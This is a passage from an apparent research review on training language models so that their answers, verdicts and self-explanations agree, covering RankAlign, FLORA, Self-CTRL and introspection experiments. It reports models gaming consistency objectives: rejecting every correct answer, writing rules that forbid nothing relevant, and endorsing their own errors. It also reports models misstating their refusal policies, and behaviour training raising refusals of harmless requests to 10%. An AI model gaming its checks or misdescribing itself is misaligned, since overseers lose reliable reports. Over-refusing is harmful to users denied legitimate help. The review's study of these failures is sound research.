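| Style | 75.9 → 93.9 | 89.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 85.3 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 → 82.8 | 75.4 → 83.7 | 85.7 → 96.7 |

Both sides improved a great deal on the task of staying in character. However, GPT-4 graded those answers, and its agreement with itself on the same task had been barely above chance.

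On trivia, by contrast, 32.5% of the model's answers were wrong after training, but only 3.6% of its pairs were inconsistent. If both figures come from the same questions, the model must have given a wrong answer and then endorsed it on at least 28.9% of them. The same calculation gives a minimum of 13.6% before training. Because the grading required an exact match, some answers marked wrong both before and after training may have been correct but worded unexpectedly.

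Consistency on plan arithmetic after training is higher than expected from the validator's general accuracy. If the validator is as accurate on the model's own answers as it is in general, and half the prompts ask for a correct answer, it should reject most of the failed attempts. Consistency could then not go much above 72% before training or 74% after it. Measured consistency was 71.2% before training, close to the limit, but 97.0% after, well above it.

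One explanation is that the validator had learned to accept the model's own wrong answers. Another is that the validator checks only whether the sum is right, not whether the model changed just one number. A model that learned to change two numbers would pass this check and still fail the task. Further training for agreement lowered the share of right answers from 63.1% after the first round to 47.5% by the third, even as consistency kept rising.

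### RankAlign and the answers a model doesn't give

A consistency score like this covers only the answers that a model writes. In April 2025, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues set a stricter standard in *RankAlign*. They gave two scores to each pair in a long list of questions and candidate answers. One was how likely the model was to write the answer, and the other was how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the answer was right. The gap between writing and judging answers is small if the two scores correlate across the whole list.

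The small open model Gemma-2-2B can complete a sentence in a way that conflicts with its answer to a yes-or-no question. Its most likely ending for "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. It also answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a low probability as the ending of "A poodle is a kind of".

RankAlign trains the validator to follow the generator. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, where the generator gives the answer in pair A a clearly higher probability than the answer in pair B, and penalises the model if it isn't more inclined to answer "yes" to A:

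loss = −ln σ(β × [ln P(yes to A) − ln P(yes to B)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss changes. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to −ln(P(yes to A) ÷ [P(yes to A) + P(yes to B)]). If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is −ln(2/3), or about 0.41. If they are swapped, so that B wrongly has the higher probability, the loss is about 1.10.

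The researchers compared RankAlign with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, with a version of consistency fine-tuning, and with direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model to prefer one response to another. They used three small models and four tasks: naming categories, finding synonyms, predicting the last word of a passage and answering trivia. RankAlign increased the correlation by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and beat the other methods. (The abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8%, but it is a gain in correlation, not a share of the gap.)

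For naming categories, the gain cost little. Gemma's correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2, and its verdicts became only slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trivia results are much less reassuring:

| Trivia, before → after RankAlign | Correlation | Correct answers accepted | Generator's rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.4 → 56.8 | 63.7% → 39.8% | 52.8 → 9.6 |
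| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.0 → 70.0 | 100% → 5.0% | 47.3 → 47.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.3 → 65.4 | 64.3% → 0.0% | 54.6 → 52.8 |

The rank score is 100 if the correct answer is always the model's most likely reply and 50 if it is always the second most likely. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was about as likely as before to come up with the correct answer, but it rejected every correct answer it was shown, while its correlation more than tripled.

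The loss function allows this because it depends only on the ratio of the two "yes" probabilities. Values of 0.008 and 0.004 give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.4, so the model can put every answer in the desired order and still reject them all. Measuring correlation doesn't reveal the problem either, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

The comparison with consistency fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. On trivia, the fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-3B's acceptance of its own answers from 3.3% to 100%, but its correlation only from 13.0 to 37.8. Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably conclude that acceptance is a limited measure of consistency. However, they used the simple score that Li and colleagues had rejected, on a task where every training answer was correct, so the model may just have learned to accept every answer.

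Pres and colleagues warn that models can satisfy a consistency measure with useless output. They recommend training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives or limiting how far the model drifts from its original version. An extra experiment with RankAlign supports this. Adding a comparison with the original model to the loss raised Gemma's rank score on trivia from 9.6 to 45.4, and also raised the correlation, to 67.5. Gemma's rank score for predicting the last word of a passage rose from 52.9 to 67.3. But the change made little difference on categories and synonyms, and it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rank score on trivia from 47.6 to 33.2.

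### Correct answers that are rarely said

A model can rate "a poodle is a mammal" as almost certainly true and still give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal" as the end of the sentence, so the poodle example isn't really a contradiction. Similarly, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but most people say "heart attack". A good validator should accept both names, even though a good generator need not make them equally likely.

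In July 2026, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how to allow for this. They imagine a rational speaker who is unsure which answers are correct but never gives one it believes to be wrong. Let V be the probability it assigns to an answer being correct, and let a be how often, on average, it picks that answer when it believes it to be correct. When asked for a right answer, it gives this one with probability

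G = V × a

Now ask the same speaker for a wrong answer. It can choose this one only if it believes it to be wrong, which has probability 1 − V. If b is how often it then picks it, the probability is

W = (1 − V) × b

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V ÷ (1 − V) = (G ÷ W) × (b ÷ a)

The left side is the validator's odds that the answer is correct. If a common word is equally common in right and wrong answers, then a = b and the last factor disappears. The corrected generator score is therefore ln G − ln W, which should match the logarithm of the validator's odds.

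Suppose the question asks for a noble gas, and compare oganesson, a correct answer that hardly anyone gives, with oxygen, a wrong answer that is a very common word. With made-up figures:

| | Oganesson | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being correct (V) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How often the speaker picks it when it can (a = b) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Probability when asked for a right answer (G) | 0.0009 | 0.005 |
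| Probability when asked for a wrong answer (W) | 0.0001 | 0.045 |
| G ÷ W | 9 | 1/9 |
| Corrected score (ln G − ln W) | 2.2 | −2.2 |

The speaker is more than five times as likely to answer "oxygen" as "oganesson", although it is fairly sure that "oxygen" is wrong. The corrected scores rank "oganesson" above "oxygen" and match the speaker's beliefs exactly.

The assumption that a = b can't be literally true. There are only seven noble gases but a huge number of wrong answers, so any one answer will usually get a smaller share of the wrong ones. But the correction only requires b ÷ a to be the same for every candidate answer to a question. A constant ratio shifts all the corrected scores equally, which leaves their order and their correlation with the validator unchanged. The correction fails if the ratio differs from answer to answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no good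 way to measure it.

### Correcting the score without training

A real model may not follow the request for a wrong answer as the imaginary speaker would. The researchers therefore estimated how common an answer is in two ways, by its probability when the prompt asks for a wrong answer and by its probability when there is no question. They tested both estimates on three tasks where models are better at checking answers than at producing them: following detailed instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of a category.

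| Correlation with the validator, untrained models | Uncorrected | Corrected by a request for a wrong answer | Corrected by the probability with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 16.3 | 25.3 | 44.0 |
| Python functions | 34.1 | 38.5 | 22.4 |
| Category members | 31.5 | 48.0 | 50.0 |

The better correction for each task closed about a third of the gap to a perfect correlation for instructions, a quarter for categories and 7% for Python. Since nobody had retrained the models, this part of the gap came from how the researchers had measured it. The corrected scores also separated right from wrong responses better on all three tasks. But the correction that worked better for instructions made the correlation worse for Python, contrary to the paper's statement that both corrections helped everywhere.

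One prompt asked for an email about boots with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Gemma-2-9b tended to give higher scores to responses that its validator rated lower, with a correlation of −0.24. Short, generic emails that ignored the placeholders scored high because they were likely pieces of text. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.64, and training raised it further to 0.75.

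### What training adds

The training method, FLORA, moves the generator's corrected scores towards the validator's ranking, which is the opposite direction to RankAlign. It compares only answers to the same question. It also trains the model on labelled examples of correct answers and correct verdicts, which should make it harder for the model to reach agreement by rejecting everything.

These labels mean that FLORA's gains don't come from consistency alone. The fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on the labels without the ranking loss. For Python, where unit tests determine which programs are right, the results for two models were:

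| | Correlation | Right program outscores wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 22.4 | 72.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, labels only | 28.5 | 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, FLORA | 76.3 | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 30.4 | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, labels only | 56.3 | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, FLORA | 68.5 | 88.9% |

The percentages come from the generator's corrected scores. For Gemma, FLORA improved both agreement and accuracy well beyond what the labels achieved, and the share of correct verdicts rose from 71.4% to 88.3%. The gain in agreement is overstated in the table, though, because the untrained model's 22.4 was calculated with the correction that had made its correlation worse. With the other correction, it would have started at 38.5.

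For Qwen, FLORA produced more agreement than the labels alone but was less accurate at telling right programs from wrong ones. A higher correlation evidently does not guarantee a better generator, even when the training includes correct answers.

Using the correction in training made a large difference only for Python. Models trained without it but still tested with it had a correlation of 60.2 instead of 76.3 for Python, 61.1 instead of 62.8 for instructions, and 73.1 instead of 73.8 for categories. The correction helped more with the generator's ability to separate right from wrong responses, adding 6.6 points for instructions and 6.3 for Python.

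All these results concern how models score a fixed set of responses, many of them written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues don't show that a trained model's own first answer is better, which is what matters to someone who asks a chatbot a question.

### Better judgement or shared mistakes

Labels from outside the model can show whether its answers and verdicts improved. It is harder to tell from them whether the validator has become a better judge or just more willing to accept the generator's mistakes, because both can happen at once. On trivia, Alpaca-30B's verdicts became slightly more accurate even as the lower bound on the share of wrong answers it endorsed doubled.

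Models share mistakes between answering and judging even without consistency training. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept about 50% of its own at the low end of this range and 79% at the high end.

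The models could not have used a label to recognise and favour their own work. Whatever led a model to misread a scan probably also led it to accept the misreading. A score that counts matching answers and verdicts would treat this agreement as consistency. Filtering for matching pairs would keep such errors in the training data, and training on them could reinforce them. The danger extends beyond factual errors, since *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that several kinds of consistency training tended to make models agree more with users' mistakes.

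The medical experiment also suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Researchers could have a model judge its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers before and after consistency training. If it became better at rejecting both, its judgement would have improved. If it accepted more of its own errors but no more of the others', its generator and validator would agree more because they shared mistakes.

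## Training a model's explanations and behaviour to agree

When a model only judges its answers "true" or "false", it can agree with itself by judging every answer true. An explanation of how a model behaves is easier to test, because it implies something about many other responses that researchers can check. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this check as a training reward in *Self-CTRL*.

### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

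The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It replied that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination. In a separate conversation, a user asked for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored, and the model complied.

The method, Self-CTRL, samples an explanation and a behaviour from two separate prompts, so the model can't fit one to the other by reading it. A scoring function, φ, gives the pair a high score if the explanation predicts the behaviour. Training then tries to raise the average score:

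average of φ(explanation, behaviour)

In explanation training, the model writes several explanations, and φ scores each against the same sample of behaviour. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Behaviour training instead scores several responses against one explanation. The researchers can also train explanations and behaviour at the same time.

Training a model's explanations fixes a different fault from training its behaviour. Training Llama's explanations to match its behaviour should teach it to admit that it will write the argument about non-Western thinkers, which makes it more honest but no safer. Training its behaviour to match its explanations should teach it to refuse, as it said it would, which is an improvement only if the rule it stated was a good one.

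### Coins with hidden biases

The first experiment used imaginary coins, because a stated probability can be scored exactly. Each of 100 named coins had its own probability of heads, between 0.1 and 0.9. Llama was asked in one prompt to write out 100 flips of a coin, and in another to write a short Python program giving the coin's probability of heads.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on flips and stated biases for 50 coins, and on flips alone for another 50. They then used 40 of the flips-only coins for explanation training and held out the other ten for testing.

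If the model writes h heads and t tails, and states a probability p for heads, the log-likelihood of its flips is:

h × ln p + t × ln(1 − p)

Suppose the model writes 8 heads in 10 flips. A stated bias of 0.5 scores 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93, and a stated bias of 0.8 scores 8 × ln 0.8 + 2 × ln 0.2 = −5.00, which is better because it is closer to zero. A stated bias of 0.9 is too high and scores −5.45. The best-scoring stated bias is always the share of heads the model actually wrote, so nobody has to supply the true bias. The researchers divide the score by the number of flips, which doesn't change the ranking. They also penalised drift in the flips, because the same weights produce the flips and the explanations.

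To compare stated and actual biases, they used R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the actual biases from their average)

R² is 1 if the model states every coin's bias exactly, and 0 if it states the coins' average bias for every coin. A negative R² means that the model's statements were less accurate than stating the average each time. For example, if three coins have biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the model states 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, R² is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.18 = −0.78.

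| R² of the stated biases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 coins used in explanation training, against the model's own flips | −0.23 | 0.65 |
| The same 40 coins, against the true biases | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 held-out coins, against the model's own flips | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The gain on the 40 coins is less impressive than the gain on the held-out coins. At each step the model tried ten programs for a coin and learned which scored best, so it could have found the right number by trial and error without using anything it knew about its flips. It never got a score for the held-out coins, so it had to state their biases using what it had learned from the flips alone.

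For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the true biases of all 90 other coins. On the held-out coins, this model scored 0.62 against its own flips and 0.69 against the true biases, and the Self-CTRL model scored 0.64 and 0.63. Feedback from the model's own flips was therefore about as useful as the correct answers for learning to report on new coins.

Ten coins are a small sample, however. Before explanation training, the model scored 0.24 on the held-out coins and −0.23 on the other 40, although it had learned both groups in the same way, so much of that difference must come from which coins were in each group. The reports also remained rough. With biases spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, an R² of 0.63 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15, so the model might state 0.55 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

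Still, the result is more encouraging than the one from the lookup task, where models that had learned to subtract couldn't reliably say so. One reason may be that Llama had already seen 50 examples of coins with both flips and a stated bias. Another may be that a bias is a single number that summarises what the model does, whereas subtraction is a step in how it gets an answer.

### Stated rules about refusing requests

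Models, including larger ones, also describe their safety rules inaccurately. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, then tested whether the models followed those policies. On average, behaviour matched the stated policy 80% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama-3.3-70B.

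Llama-3.3-70B claimed to always refuse in 36 of the 45 categories, but it refused only 56% of the harmful requests in their original wording and 19% of the reworded versions. The high score for o4-mini excludes 13 categories in which it didn't state a rule clear enough to test. Some of the low scores may be too low, because a keyword search first sorted the responses and could have missed unusually worded refusals.

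Pres and colleagues adapted Mittal's way of asking for rules. For each category of request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to state in two or three sentences what it would and would not write, and under what conditions. Training used 756 requests from eight categories.

No formula can determine whether a response follows a rule written in English, so the researchers used a panel of eight judges, each the same Llama model with different instructions. Four judged from the standpoint of a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four from a standpoint that rejected one. They expected the judges to disagree about vague rules, such as "be respectful", but agree about precise ones. The score φ was the panel's average probability of answering yes when asked whether the response complied with the rule.

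| | Untrained | Explanation training | Both | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when its rule said it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Gain in predicting refusals from the rule | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 15.0% | a smaller fall | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1–3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

For the first row, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. The row shows the share of "refuse" requests that Llama refused, which rose from 36% to 92% with explanation training. After training, Llama also accepted 99% of the "accept" requests.

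The second row uses the measure from Mayne and colleagues, the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that an explanation delivers. Gemini predicted Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. It was right 73% of the time without a rule, about 71% with the untrained model's rules, and about 95% with the rules from explanation training.

Behaviour training made the model much safer on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but its rules became less useful for predicting its behaviour. The researchers point out that its responses were easier to predict without any rule (Gemini's accuracy was 78.5%), which left less room for improvement. That could make a gain smaller, but it can't explain why reading the rule lowered Gemini's accuracy to about 72% (a score of −0.29). The researchers also suggest that the model may have learned to satisfy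 its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1–3% to 10%. That increase would be noticeable to users, though the paper's summary says the safety gain came without a substantial one. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, stayed within about two points of the original 62%.

It is also unclear how much the stated rules contributed to the change in behaviour. A comparison model learned from a judge that saw only its responses and decided whether they fitted the model's own values. This comparison model refused slightly more of Gemini's "refuse" requests than the model trained to follow its stated rules.

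### Rules that forbid very little

Explanation training changed the subjects of the model's stated rules as well as their accuracy. In one example, a user asked for a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects a software company should prioritise. Before explanation training, the model wrote the policy, although its stated rule limited what it would write about itself. After the training, it still wrote the policy, but the rule it stated for requests about AI and human control was that it wouldn't give instructions for hacking credit card systems, describe suicide methods or explain how to commit physical harm.

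All eight judges accepted this pair, although they had instructions to reject any rule irrelevant to the request. The part of the rule about what the model was willing to write may have persuaded them, but the prohibitions had nothing to do with the subject. The same thing happened with requests about university admissions and family holidays.

Almost any response satisfies a rule like this. The coin experiment didn't have this loophole because it scored a stated bias only by the probability it gave to the flips that occurred. The researchers wanted their judges to estimate how likely a response was under the rule, but the estimates varied too little to be useful for training. They instead asked whether the response complied, and call this their biggest limitation.

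The loophole may account for part of the rise from 36% to 92%. If a rule mentions only extreme harms, the requests Gemini writes to test it tend to be extreme too, and most chatbots would refuse them. After explanation training, one rule prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and the matching test request was for a way to engineer a lethal virus.

The improvement on borderline requests is harder to dismiss, because Gemini had to predict the model's behaviour on the same requests with and without the rule. A narrow rule can help there by showing that the model will go along with nearly anything short of an extreme harm. This is useful to know and more accurate than the original promise to avoid discrimination, but a user learns little from it about how the model handles any particular subject.

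Earlier versions of the training failed more obviously. Models came to say that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which was arguably true but didn't help predict their behaviour. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific criteria and used judges with conflicting views. Behaviour training carried the opposite risk, that the model would claim to refuse everything and then do so, so the researchers added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule didn't forbid.

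The panel's scores also rose on two categories that the researchers had kept out of training, hate speech and requests involving children or other vulnerable people. This is evidence that the training transferred, but the same panel had supplied the reward. If the model had learned to write rules that the judges accept too easily, its scores on these categories would also rise.

Another small model, Qwen3-8B, gained much less. It complied with nearly every training request even before training, so its behaviour rarely tested the part of a rule about refusing. A vague rule could therefore score as well as a specific one. The researchers recommend including enough requests on both sides of the boundary a rule describes.

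### Labels from inside the network

Self-CTRL compares explanations only with outputs, so it couldn't have corrected Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it "carried the 1" when adding 36 and 59. That explanation predicts the answer, 95, just as well as a true description would. Researchers need evidence about the internal mechanism to reward the true description.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first published in November 2025, obtained such evidence from interpretability experiments and fine-tuned models to predict the results. They used three tasks:

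- **Describing features.** The model receives a direction in its own internal activity and has to describe the text that activates it, such as city names. The correct descriptions came from an automated labelling procedure.
- **Predicting an intervention.** A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
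- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** A multiple-choice question comes with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the answer would be without the hint.

The researchers also tested whether a model could learn to explain itself better than another model could learn to explain it. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. For Qwen3-8B, the share of predictions that were exactly right was:

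| | Qwen3-8B explaining itself | Llama-3.1-8B explaining Qwen | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Llama was also better than Qwen at explaining Llama, by 48.6% to 41.7% on interventions and 63.8% to 56.7% on hints. Training taught the models something that prompting alone didn't bring out, and each had an advantage in explaining itself.

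But the advantage doesn't require much insight into the mechanism. In the hint task, Qwen can answer the question as if the hint weren't there and report the result. Llama can do the same, but it will often get its own answer instead of Qwen's. In the intervention task, Qwen still got 59.9% right when the researchers withheld the inserted internal activity, so it could make most of its correct predictions from the text of the question.

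Describing features depends more directly on internal activity, and on this task the advantage extended to closely related models. On a 100-point scale for matching the reference descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when describing its own features. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, scored 77.0 on the same features. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers first trained a translation between its internal activity and Llama-3.1-8B's.

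An explainer's advantage therefore depends on how closely its internal activity resembles the target's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage follows from the architecture, since a model already works in its own representational space, and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The advantage is still useful in practice. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

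The reference descriptions were unreliable. When the researchers reviewed 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed over 40 of the zeros to poor reference descriptions and only about 27 to clear errors by the explainer. A model trained to agree with an interpretability method will also learn that method's mistakes.

None of the three tasks requires the model to describe a procedure. A model that has learned to predict whether an intervention will change "France" to "Italy" has not learned to explain how it retrieves the capital. Interventions on addition features could provide similar labels for arithmetic, but turning thousands of such results into a correct explanation of a method would be a further step.

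### Explanations that keep up with the model

Fine-tuning complicates calling any of this self-explanation. Li and colleagues took their labels from the original model, but training changes the model that gives the explanations. By the end, it may be accurately describing how it used to behave.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the new behaviour conflicted with the original, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements about people's stories and 63% for refusals.

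This is surprising because nobody had trained the model on explanations of its new behaviour. Without the penalty for drift, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The researchers suggest that when the labels stay mostly true during training, the model learns to connect its explanations to whatever produces its behaviour. In one test, they controlled the share of labels that were true of the model at each step. The effect appeared when at least 70% were true, but not at 60%.

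They also changed the model's internal activity while it processed the hint questions. Changes that shifted its answers tended to shift its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This comes close to showing that the explanations are grounded, since they changed when the internal state behind the behaviour changed. However, the explanation prompt included the original question, so the model may have produced its explanation partly by working out the answer again.

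Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new kinds of prompt and on the hint task, which was not part of their training.

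Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models made these predictions through introspection or privileged access to their internal state. Open-ended explanations of the models' behaviour would be more useful than yes-or-no predictions, but training models to write them gave weaker and mixed results.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites a negative result for the privileged access hypothesis. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models. Apparent introspection may therefore be general reasoning about how such models behave.

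### The general case for consistency, and the objections

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues argue that many faults of language models are invisible in any single response. A model that agrees with whatever each user believes may seem reasonable in every conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares them. They propose adding a term for such comparisons to ordinary training:

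ordinary training score + λ × average of φ(related prompts and their outputs)

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. Depending on the choice of φ, the same objective can reward a model for giving the same answer to a reworded question, for stating how often it will be right, or for describing its own rules accurately.

One of their proposed uses concerns the gap between solving a task and explaining it. Models can learn to predict the positions of planets without being able to state the laws of motion. Training could score a model's stated law by how many of the model's predictions it reproduces. The law would have to be simpler than the model, because otherwise it could just restate the predictions.

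Critics could reply that this only moves the difficulty into designing φ. Pres and colleagues answer that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than producing consistent ones. That is true for coins, where a formula judges consistency. It is less convincing for refusals, where the judges accepted rules about credit card hacking as accounts of how a model handles questions about AI.

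Another objection is that a model could avoid contradicting itself only because it is uselessly cautious. Self-CTRL used both safeguards that the position paper recommends, ordinary training objectives and limits on drift, but still needed specially designed prompts and judges.

Another objection is that, in machine learning, general methods trained on more data have often outperformed methods with structure that researchers built in by hand. Pres and colleagues reply that they would constrain a model's behaviour across related prompts, not its architecture, so the model could still benefit from scale.

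Consistency may also make a model less flexible, if it does better by adapting to its context or by using a strategy that it can't easily describe. The position paper leaves open how large this loss would be, but argues that some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile in high-stakes work if the model could reliably explain itself. The Self-CTRL experiments found little loss on MMLU. However, the training covered refusals and stated rules, so a test of general knowledge was unlikely to show whether the model had given up any strategy that was hard to describe.

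## Whether training closes the gap or hides it

Training can raise the score of a model's explanations by teaching the model to describe itself more accurately or to write whatever scores well. Self-CTRL showed signs of both. After training, the model's rules predicted its refusals much better, but some of the rules prohibited almost nothing relevant.

### Reports of learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained one of the clearest successes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had five weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

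score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and a is its value on a common scale. In a made-up example, suppose Macbeth's only weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for area scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so he prefers the first.

Plunkett and colleagues showed the models 50 of each character's choices but never the weights behind them. They then gave the models new pairs of options and estimated which weights best explained the models' choices. The estimated weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect.

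In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo explains almost none of the result.

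A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared). The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, or about 55% of the variation. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

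Nobody had told the models the weights of the characters they were tested on, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. Their reports also improved for 100 new characters whose choices they had never seen, where they had to rely on their own ideas of, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

I put less weight on this last improvement. A model's own ideas about cereal aren't random, so another model could probably guess many of them. The training may also have taught the models how to fill in the answer, such as by giving negative numbers to attributes they count against an option. Comparing the same model before and after training can't separate these effects from better self-knowledge.

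### A remembered fact or an observed decision

*Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but objects that the models may not have observed their own decisions. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have taught them a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" along with the tendency to choose accordingly. The models could then recall that fact as they recall the capital of France. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

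The objection rests on a demanding definition of introspection, which requires privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means the report depends on internal states and couldn't be worked out from the input alone. Second-order computation means the network represents something about its own states and doesn't merely use them. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal states, but it isn't introspecting by this definition. Even an accurate report about internal states may not qualify, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed some threshold could be right nearly every time without monitoring those states in the sense the definition requires.

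If a user only wants to know the weights, a remembered fact is as good as an observation as long as it stays true. The first experiment is fairly reassuring about this, because training on choices alone was enough to change the reports. But a remembered fact describes a standing preference, not what happened in a particular calculation, so a model can't use it to answer a user who asks "How did you get 95?"

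Lindsey sets out four criteria that make it easier to see what is missing:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "carried the 1" fails here.
- **Grounding.** The description must change if the state it describes changes. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality.** The influence must not pass through the model's own written output. A model that rereads its strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it fails this criterion.
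- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register a fact about its state before or while it reports it. If researchers stimulate the neurons for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may simply have pushed out the word.

The reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment were moderately accurate. They were also internal, because the models weren't shown their choices when they stated the weights. It is less certain that the reports were grounded, because fine-tuning changed the choices and the reports together, and the researchers didn't alter the weights inside the trained network to see whether the reports would change too. The experiment wasn't designed to test for a metacognitive representation.

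### Reports of injected concepts

Lindsey tested grounding by injecting concepts into a model, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. When he injected the pattern for text in capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, did this about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength. He acknowledges that he didn't directly demonstrate metacognitive representations.

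Later experiments suggest that models often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it correctly named at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple".

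Neither model reported an injection when there was none. But at one setting where Qwen often detected injections, it also answered yes in 29% of injected trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. The researchers conclude that Qwen does detect injections at some layers, because it answered yes more often about injections than about hands. Naming the concept seems to depend on a process separate from detection, perhaps because the injected pattern gradually makes the model more likely to write the word. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study gave reasons that didn't depend on what had influenced them.

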